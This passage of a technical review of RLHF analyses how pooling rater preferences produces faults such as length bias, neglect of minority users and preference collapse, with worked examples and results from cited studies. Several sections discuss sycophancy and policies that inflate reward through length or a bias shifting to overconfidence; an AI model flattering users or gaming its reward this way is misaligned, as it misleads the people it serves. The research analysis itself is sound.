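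Dong and colleagues measured both parts on simulated annotators and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). In every dataset, adding dimensions to the embedding lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that a richer representation can hurt. They report the results as curves, which show the direction of the changes more clearly than their size.

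The experiments support the claim that a finer embedding exposes more disagreement, but they don't show that developers should make embeddings coarser. If a finer embedding keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, the layer that computes the score can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons can't rise. Any increase in the total loss must then come from restrictions on the scores or from incomplete fitting. The theorem in the paper restricts the scores, and the DPO experiments evaluated a fixed policy without refitting it at each dimension.

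### How often people's choices are intransitive

Pooled comparisons can look intransitive because raters make mistakes, because they disagree with one another, or because one person's stable preferences form a cycle. To find out how often individuals have such cycles, researchers would need each rater to judge every pair among three answers several times.

Many preference datasets can't show whether a person's preferences form a cycle. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the answers to a prompt together, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. A cycle could appear only if researchers pooled several contractors' rankings of the same answers. Jester and Sushi have the same limitation, since they record each person's ratings or ranking.

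MT-Bench records people's direct choices between chatbot answers, but the loss in agreement that Dong and colleagues report for it can't be used to estimate how often human choices form cycles. That figure pools different judges, and it also rises when preferences have a consistent order that doesn't fit Bradley-Terry. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters can't be used for this either, because any mixture of slips, disagreement and cycles could produce it.

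The evidence is more direct for language models, which sometimes replace human raters. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city had more inhabitants and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

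The researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any choice model with one fixed value per item and independent, identically distributed errors satisfies this condition. The language models violated it by more than such errors could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

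Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices mix several orderings, each of them consistent. To test this, they fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which often predicted new choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model did. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas, the fitted mixture was equivalent to 4.9 equally weighted orderings. But a mixture can't be the whole explanation, because one ordering was enough for Gemma 3 12B in three of the four tasks, and its choices still failed the transitivity test.

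They also fitted the mixture to existing human choices on the car dilemmas and found the equivalent of 2.6 orderings. These choices came from many people, so the result may reflect disagreement among them. Neither the human nor the machine results show how often a person comparing two chatbot answers would choose in a cycle.

### What this predicts for the five faults

Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open which failures other than jailbreaks hidden context contributes to, but their theorem allows some predictions.

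Hidden context can lead long answers to win more comparisons even if no rater values length itself. Suppose a question about aspirin comes equally often from patients who want to know the dose, students who want to know how the drug works and journalists who want its history. There is a short answer for each group and a long answer that covers all three subjects. Everyone likes the short answer meant for them best and the long answer second, and is indifferent between the other two. The long answer beats each short one two-thirds of the time, because it loses only among the people that short answer was written for.

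Bradley-Terry fits these choices exactly by scoring the long answer 0.69 points above each short one. If the reference policy writes all four answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes the long one 1,024 times as often as any of the short ones. A general pairwise model would also favour the long answer. Favouring it is reasonable if nobody can tell who is asking, but becomes a fault when the conversation reveals the user's purpose and the training data don't connect that purpose with the raters' choices. In that case, giving the reward model each rater's purpose should shorten the answers, whereas they would stay long if raters simply liked length.

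Whether formatting helps might depend on where the answer will appear, which a single score leaves out. A list can help someone scanning a web page but annoy someone who wants to paste the text into a letter. A single score would impose the majority's preferred format on both, giving some readers too many lists and others too few. If nearly all readers find the formatting excessive, something other than this missing context must be the cause.

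Sycophancy fits this mechanism less well. The user's belief is usually in the prompt, so the reward model receives it, but it may not receive any information about whether the rater shares that belief. Suppose raters who share the belief choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and other raters choose it 20% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the pooled rate is 55% and the agreeing answer leads by only 0.20 points, compared with 2.20 if every rater shared the belief. Mixing raters with different beliefs weakens the reward for agreement, so strong sycophancy probably requires the labels themselves to favour agreement.

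How a rater judges an overconfident answer depends on whether the rater can check the facts. Suppose 70% of raters can't check them and choose a confident but false answer 70% of the time, while the other 30% can check and choose it 20% of the time. The false answer then wins 55% of comparisons, because the Borda count gives uninformed choices the same weight as informed ones. Recording who checked the facts would let designers learn from the informed raters, but the uninformed choices would still be a case of label bias.

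Neglect of minority preferences follows most directly from the theorem. When raters choose between two answers, the one most of them prefer gets the higher score, no matter how much the choice matters to the minority.

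## Minority preferences

RLHF can lose a minority's preference at three steps. Developers may recruit too few of its members as raters. Pooling everyone's choices into one score ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Optimisation can then make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot where all three can happen, because most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students.

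### The college-aid example in numbers

Siththaranjan and colleagues give no utilities for their example, so these are illustrative. High-income students make up 80% of users. They gain nothing from an answer about the grant and 1 from an answer about something else, such as essay advice. The other 20% gain 10 from the grant answer and nothing from the other answer.

Always giving the other content produces an average utility of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, while always giving the grant information produces 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. But if every student picks the answer worth more to them, the other content wins 80% of comparisons and scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points higher.

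Optimisation then widens the lead. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often, the optimal policy favours the other content by 4 to 1 at β = 1 and by 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, at β = 0.1. Training lowers average utility from 1.4 under the reference policy to 1.04 at β = 1 and 0.80 at β = 0.1.

Under-sampling widens the lead. If only 5% of raters come from low-income families, the odds at β = 1 rise to 19 to 1, and the share of answers with grant information falls from 20% to 5%. Recruiting the missing raters would restore the 20%, but the other content would still score higher. Better recruitment would reverse the ranking only if most of the students the company wanted to serve had low incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the customers as biased towards high incomes, so their example combines the effects of a skewed sample and pooling.

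Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that raters don't always represent the general population, and that nothing guarantees which raters judge which answers. A group could therefore be fairly represented among the raters and still judge none of the answers to the prompts on which it disagrees with everyone else. According to *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), about a thousand raters, most of them from Western, educated and rich populations, supply the preference data for systems with hundreds of millions of users.

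Some developers also discard minority votes before fitting the score. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority label when several raters judge a pair. If five randomly chosen students judge each pair, the majority label favours the other content 94% of the time instead of 80%. At β = 1, the grant information then appears in 6% of answers.

### Preference collapse

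Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences.

In the simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. A policy that maximises the reward with no penalty always gives the first answer. With a KL penalty of coefficient β and equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the first answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

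But the penalty also makes the policy's answers depend on how often the reference policy gives each one. If the reference policy gives the majority's answer 99 times as often as the minority's, an 80–20 split among raters becomes a 396-to-1 split in the trained policy's answers at β = 1. If the reference policy favours the minority's answer by the same factor, that answer appears 96% of the time, and the majority's preference nearly disappears. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't remove this dependence. Stopping training early reduces it, but the training target stays biased.

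Such lopsided reference policies seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and calculated how the reference policy split its probability between them. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer usually got nearly all of the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and so shrinks exponentially as the text grows. These results probably overstate how often a whole opinion disappears, because they measure particular texts and an opinion can survive in other wordings.

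With their bonus for varied output, the matching regulariser, the objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The policy that maximises this gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), which yields 80% and 20% for the college chatbot regardless of the reference policy. Unmodified, the method ruined OPT-1.3B's writing. The model's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is token by token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happened because meaningless strings vastly outnumber natural sentences and the reward model gives each such string some probability. They therefore limited the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy.

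A model that matches the raters' proportions still gives the minority's preferred answer, but not specifically to the minority. Every student, rich or poor, would get the grant information one time in five, and the average utility would be 1.04.

### How much welfare comparisons can miss

So far the students have always picked the answer they value more. If each of them instead follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, low-income students still choose the grant information almost every time, but high-income students, whose utility for the other content is only 1 higher, choose it 73% of the time. The grant information then wins 41.5% of comparisons instead of 20%. If all the utilities were half as large, it would win 50.1%. People who care little choose almost at random, so those who care a lot have more influence on the result.

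Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much welfare a method can still miss when people choose in this way. They define

distortion = highest average utility within the KL limit / average utility of the trained policy

and take the worst case over all populations, with utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited comparisons. Always giving the other content in the college example has a ratio of 2.0/0.8 = 2.5.

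Their bounds depend on how reliably people choose what they value more. A user picks A over B with probability σ(η(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's utility. Gölz and colleagues write β for η, but their β is unrelated to the KL weight. Dividing the college utilities by 10 puts them on the 0-to-1 scale and makes η = 10. For large η, the worst cases are approximately as follows.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
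|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between η and η²/4 | at least exponential in η |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | η/2 | η/2 |

Nash learning looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. At η = 10, it is guaranteed to achieve at least a fifth of the best average utility. RLHF and DPO have no such guarantee under a KL limit, and no bound in terms of η holds for them if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

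Part of the loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens. At η = 10, a utility gap of 0.01 moves the probability of a user's choice 2.5 percentage points from even, and a gap of 1 moves it 50 points. The second gap is 100 times as large but has 20 times the effect, so comparisons undercount the strong preference by a factor of five. Gölz and colleagues base a proof on this effect. Suppose 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values it at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits the population evenly, so no method can identify the special answer from one comparison per user, although its average utility is five times that of any other answer.

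RLHF loses more because its scores depend on which comparisons are in the data. Suppose η = 10 and there are three answers, a, b and c. One user in 2,000 values only b, at 1, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility of a is about 200 times that of b. Suppose also that c appears in the data 10,000 times as often as either of the others, so raters nearly always compare a and b with c and nearly always choose c. They reject b slightly less often than a because a few users strongly prefer b, so b gets a higher score. If the reference policy almost never writes c, and the KL limit keeps c rare, training can only shift probability between a and b, and it shifts nearly all of it to b.

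In this case a tiny minority overrides almost everyone, so distortion can mean neglecting the majority as well as neglecting minorities. The case requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be under a KL limit when the data match those answers.

### Why averaging choices is not averaging rewards

When users differ, DPO can fail to maximise average utility because the average of their choice probabilities does not equal the choice probability of an average user, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In the college example, the grant information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 more on average, so an average user would choose it 77% of the time, but the actual mixture of students chooses it 41.5% of the time. *Algorithmic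 Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes this discrepancy as a variance term that depends on how widely preferences vary.

Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine the average reward, but Shirali and colleagues show that some information about the raters helps. Knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, there is a loss function that finds the best policy, but they prove that any such loss must discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding them but takes more compute and storage.

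In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, yet DPO ranks medium slightly ahead. At β = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, DPO would write the medium summary 1.14 times as often as either of the others. The policy with the best average reward would write each of the others 28 times as often as the medium one.

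Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated each option's reward for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The Borda count, which DPO's ranking follows, put the third of the four options first, although it was each group's second or third choice. The last option, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. The respondents were reporting their own plans, so the survey shows how the two rankings can differ when real people disagree, but not that a chatbot caused harm.

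### What researchers have measured

Evidence from deployed language models rarely separates the three steps. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* repeats a figure of over 99% as evidence that RLHF erases minority perspectives. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites the same 2023 study as finding that models correlate up to 0.3 points more strongly with the opinions of liberal, educated and Western populations than with those of other groups. These figures describe models that are now several generations old, and they fit several explanations, including bias in the pretraining text.

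Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to study the reward model on its own in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, which favoured concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. A single reward model agreed with the three groups' choices 56.2%, 41.2% and 40.3% of the time. When the researchers clustered raters by the answers they had chosen and fitted a separate reward model to each cluster, agreement rose to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%.

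The paper attributes the low figures to majority dominance, but each group had 20 raters, so there was no majority. The single model's overall agreement was 46.9%, below the 50% expected by chance. Incompatible tastes can explain why a pooled score serves some groups badly, but not why it does worse than chance overall, so poor estimation probably contributed. The researchers trained no policy, so the effect of optimisation is untested.

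The best measurement on real people comes from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which used human ratings of four coffees. The paper simulated one comparison per respondent from the ratings, then used held-out ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more utility. Conditioning the policy on group membership reduced this to 1.08. The gap could be larger elsewhere, since people who disagree about coffee probably differ less in what they stand to lose than students who need financial aid and those who don't.

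### Whether a better preference model would help

In the version of the college example where students always choose what they value more, a general pairwise model would predict the same 80–20 split as Bradley-Terry, so by the substitution test the Bradley-Terry formula is not the cause of the failure. Nash learning doesn't preserve the grant information either. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without regularisation, it puts all its probability on any answer that a majority prefers to each alternative.

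A compromise loses even when it is only slightly worse for the majority. Suppose a third answer gives the other content and adds one line about the grant. Its utility is 0.9 for high-income students and 9 for low-income ones, so its average utility is 2.52, higher than that of either original answer. High-income students still prefer the version without the extra line, so the compromise loses to it 80–20. The comparisons don't record that high-income students would lose 0.1 from the compromise and low-income students would gain 9.

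Telling the policy who is asking solves the problem. It can then give grant information to low-income students and other content to the rest, for an average of 2.8, which no single answer for everyone can match. The failure therefore comes from a wrong preference model only if "wrong" includes leaving out context. Gölz and colleagues' three-answer case is different, because there a general pairwise model would record that most users prefer a to b, and Nash learning would act on that preference.

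Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that takes the user's group memberships as input, and prove that every group gets the distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. The per-group bound matters because a population average can hide one group's total loss. For example, always giving the other content has a distortion of 2.5 over all students, but low-income students get nothing.

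This helps only if group membership is informative about preferences. If it isn't, no method can improve on the worst-case bound. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. Small groups also require larger samples, because the error in the guarantee depends on how many raters belong to the group. A group one-tenth the size needs ten times as many raters in the full sample for the same accuracy.

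### Changing the welfare rule

Even if the policy can't know who is asking, designers can choose a different way to weigh groups against each other. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximises the utility of the worst-off group. Another option is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities (unrelated to Nash learning). Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare is higher for the first.

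For the college chatbot, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Answers with grant information | High-income utility | Low-income utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | about 1 in a million | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Max-min | 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Nash welfare | 20% | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Highest average | 100% | 0.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
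| Answer depends on income | 100% for low-income students only | 1.00 | 10.00 | 2.80 |

Max-min gives low-income students less grant information than ordinary RLHF does at β = 1. They value it so highly that a small amount brings their utility level with everyone else's, and max-min then adds no more. This result depends on how utility is scaled, which can't be determined from the comparisons. If designers measured each group's utility as a fraction of its best possible outcome, max-min would raise the share of answers with grant information from 9% to 50%.

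Shirali and colleagues object to both max-min and Nash welfare because they depend on facts about rewards that people's choices don't reveal. Adding 100 to every reward of one group changes none of its choices, but it can change which group max-min treats as worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. The average is the weighted sum that treats people equally. To use max-min or Nash welfare, designers would have to decide what counts as zero for each group.

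An egalitarian rule would also require more than one comparison from each rater. With only one, an even split could mean that everybody is indifferent or that two camps hold strong opposite views, and the rule treats those cases differently. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Another option is to ask for ratings instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on utilities recovers the average utility even when context is hidden, but in practice this requires people to use the rating scale in the same way.

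A rule that protects the worst-off group, such as MaxMin-RLHF, works only as well as the estimate of what that group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF on writing film reviews with a chosen sentiment, using groups that the researchers constructed. As the minority shrank from 20% of the data to 1%, its average score fell by 12.3%. With a variant that learns features common to all groups, and so has more data for each, the score fell by 5.5%. The rule was the same throughout, so the decline came from worse estimates of the minority's preferences.

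### When the majority should decide

Majority rule has a good defence where one answer must serve everyone. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as areas where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual preferences. A vote also counts each person equally, and designers don't have to judge who feels more strongly, which people could exaggerate. Dai and Fleisig argue that the properties a voting rule should have depend on the decision. Where majority rule is appropriate, a policy that always gives the majority's answer is working correctly, and a policy that gave each answer as often as raters chose it would introduce errors.

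RLHF differs from majority rule. Its scores follow the Borda count, which can rank the majority's favourite second when there are three or more answers. Most users also have no say in who the raters are or which questions they judge. And the same people may lose every time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* notes that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of the three.

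The defence also assumes that every student must get the same answer, but the college chatbot could ask students whether they need financial aid before answering.

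## Length bias

People want answers of different lengths for different purposes. RLHF may produce long answers because the reward model isn't given the purpose, which would be a fault of the preference model. But if raters prefer long answers whatever the purpose, the labels are at fault. Or raters may care about accuracy and coverage while the reward model predicts their choices from length, which would be an estimation error. Optimisation would lengthen answers in all three cases, so longer answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

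### How much of the reward comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how far the gains from RLHF depend on length. They trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, with PPO on three datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, and its labels come from human raters.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
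- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, and the label depends on its instructions. For example, a reply that it wrote when told to be unhelpful counts as the worse one.

The researchers sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bucket:

equal-length gain = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (R_after(b) − R_before(b))

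Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b, N is the total number of answers, and R_before(b) and R_after(b) are the average rewards in that bucket before and after PPO. If PPO had only made answers longer, this gain would be close to zero.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 59 | 203 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 94 | 257 |
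| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2% | 27% | 53% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from a shift to longer answers, and only about 2% came from other changes. The 2% is rough because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. When the researchers tripled the KL weight, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Stack's share may be higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

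The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. OpenAI language models, prompted to act as raters, compared the new answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

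Even if these judges favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced answers averaging 141 tokens, which won 48% of the time. The length-only policy won more often with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach its target length by writing more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, the average length rose to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Either way, a better win rate after RLHF doesn't show that the reward model learned anything beyond length.

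### What balancing the data shows

In all three datasets, the longer answer won more often than the shorter one. To test whether this imbalance caused the bias, the researchers grouped the comparisons by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. They then discarded comparisons until the longer answer won half the time in each group.

They also tried random pairing, which adds comparisons between an answer to the prompt and an answer to a different prompt. The answer to the prompt always counts as the preferred one, even if raters had rejected it in its original pair. In the table, the correlation is between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt, and accuracy is the share of test comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly.

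| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the original data | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Correlation, random pairs added | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 73.1% | 61.9% |
| Accuracy, random pairs added | 62.5% | 80% | 72.6% |

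On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed the correlation between length and reward, so the reward model had learned to favour length from the imbalance in the labels. This doesn't prove the raters liked length, since the same imbalance would appear if the more accurate answers were usually longer. The reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance after balancing, so it learned little from the labels once length stopped helping.

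But the WebGPT labels did contain other information. Bu, Huo and colleagues repeated the test in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) with Vicuna-7B, a later model from the Llama family. Balancing lowered their correlation from 0.51 to −0.11, but accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%. Since the labels came from the same dataset, the earlier near-chance result was probably partly a failure of estimation.

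Balancing worked best on Stack. The reward model still predicted 61.9% of the upvote comparisons correctly, so it could learn something other than length. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time.

RLCD is harder to explain. Its labels record only how someone prompted a language model, so no rater's preference for length could have affected them. After balancing, longer answers had no overall advantage either, yet the correlation stayed at 0.62. One possible reason is that the reward model learned to use length as a shortcut. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's predictions during training on the original data and found that it gave most pairs of answers nearly equal scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even if the label favoured the shorter one.

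But RLCD doesn't prove that the length bias came from estimation. Balancing applied to the dataset as a whole, so longer answers could still have been preferred for some kinds of prompt and shorter ones for others. A feature that makes replies better, such as specific detail, could also have been more common in the longer test answers.

Random pairing gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. The comparisons it adds weren't meant to change how the reward model treats length, but on WebGPT they halved the correlation between length and reward while accuracy rose by one point. The original reward model therefore relied on length more than was necessary to predict the raters' choices. But weakening the correlation didn't always shorten the policy's answers. Their average length fell from 230 to 139 tokens on WebGPT, hardly changed on Stack and rose from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

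Length penalties are less informative than balancing about why a reward model favours long answers, because they discourage long answers whatever the reason. When Singhal and colleagues added a penalty on WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training, which suggests that PPO could find few other ways to increase it. On RLCD, the average answer fell from 94 to 72 tokens, and the policy trained with the penalty won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF policy.

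A policy can learn to write shorter answers while the underlying fault may remain. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a length penalty that shortened answers but made the policy overconfident. They prove that even testers who know the true reward can't tell from scores on a fixed test set whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature. Testers have to examine what the retrained policy writes.

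### Length growth under DPO

DPO lengthens answers too. In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long.

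Optimisation could explain part of this growth. If only length matters, even WebGPT's 55.7% corresponds to a score gap of 0.23 points, which at β = 0.1 would raise the long answer's share from 50% to 91%. Park and colleagues found that a smaller β led to longer answers. But many of their policy's answers were longer than almost any in the comparisons, so the labels provided little information about them.

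The researchers calculated DPO's implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref). It had little or no correlation with length on the training comparisons, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the bias appears when DPO extrapolates to answers unlike those in its data, which would make it an estimation error.

That range probably overstates the error. The implicit reward sums one term per token. When the text is sampled from the policy, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the sum tends to grow with length even if the policy is not biased toward long answers.

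Park and colleagues also added a length term to the DPO loss. With this term, weakly constrained policies wrote answers about as short as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were almost 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Raising β also shortens answers, but it loses improvements unrelated to length.

Other work looks for the cause of length bias in the training procedure. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, and reports that a modified loss shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) studies DPO over repeated rounds of training and finds that preserving the features of human preferences during those rounds shortened answers more than either a length penalty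 or the length term from Park and colleagues.

### When a longer answer is better

Some of the demand for length is legitimate. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where they expect people to want a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer will do. Their reward model has separate outputs for quality and length, and a third output that uses the prompt to decide how much length should count:

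score = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y)

On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation with length from 0.51 to −0.02, while accuracy rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.2%. The policy trained on the new score wrote 228 tokens on average, against 261 for the ordinary policy. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37% of the time and the ordinary policy's 28%; the rest were ties. The policy trained on balanced data wrote only 125 tokens and lost to the ordinary policy by 45% to 25%, so removing the influence of length from every prompt seems to have gone too far.

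The paper also divides the comparisons into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones, but these labels record only whether the longer answer won, so they can't show which questions call for a long answer. The ordinary reward model was wrong in 64% of the pairs where the shorter answer won and 19% of those where the longer one did. Balancing changed these figures to 37% and 44%.

Better evidence comes from four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, where the correlation between length and human ratings varied. The ordinary reward model relied heavily on length in all four, while the prompt-dependent model relied on it in a way that matched the human correlations more closely. People can still rate long posts higher for reasons other than length, such as better advice.

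Labelling instructions can also affect length bias. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and found that its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO on that reward didn't lengthen the answers, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless. Labellers can therefore prefer longer answers under one instruction and shorter answers under another, and the instruction becomes hidden context when developers pool helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

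An ordinary reward model already receives the prompt, so it can learn which questions call for detail. If it still favours length on every prompt, the error is one of estimation. Adding the prompt-dependent weight also didn't consistently improve accuracy, which fell from 64.5% to 63.3% with Llama-3-8B and from 63.3% to 62.9% with Vicuna-13B.

The benefit of extra words may also level off once an answer covers the question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) fitted a flexible curve to a reward model's scores as a function of length. The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep penalizing longer answers after extra length had stopped raising their reward. The curve doesn't hold quality constant, so its early rise may reflect both length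 bias and better answers.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the curve. The table gives its accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer answer won | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Pairs where the shorter answer won | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% |

Two scores that treat length very differently thus predicted the choices about equally well, so overall accuracy can't determine how much length should count.

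Length bias can also come from style. *CoLD* (2025) studies process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. It attributes their length bias partly to redundant phrasing and wordy transitions, whose effect isn't proportional to token count. To correct the bias, it combines a simple length penalty with a learned estimate of that effect.

### Where current reward models stand

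Not all recent reward models favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each model scored an incorrect answer and two versions of a correct one, a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose version averaging 477. A model unaffected by length would score the concise and verbose versions above the incorrect answer equally often.

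An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the verbose version. Several newer ones penalised it and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues explain that developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, which can produce the opposite bias.

Yet rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, which the researchers cite as an example of this overcorrection, still correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models. The correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. A reward model can penalise needless words and still score longer answers higher on average, presumably because they often contain more useful content. Correlations alone, including those from 2023, are therefore weak evidence of a bias.

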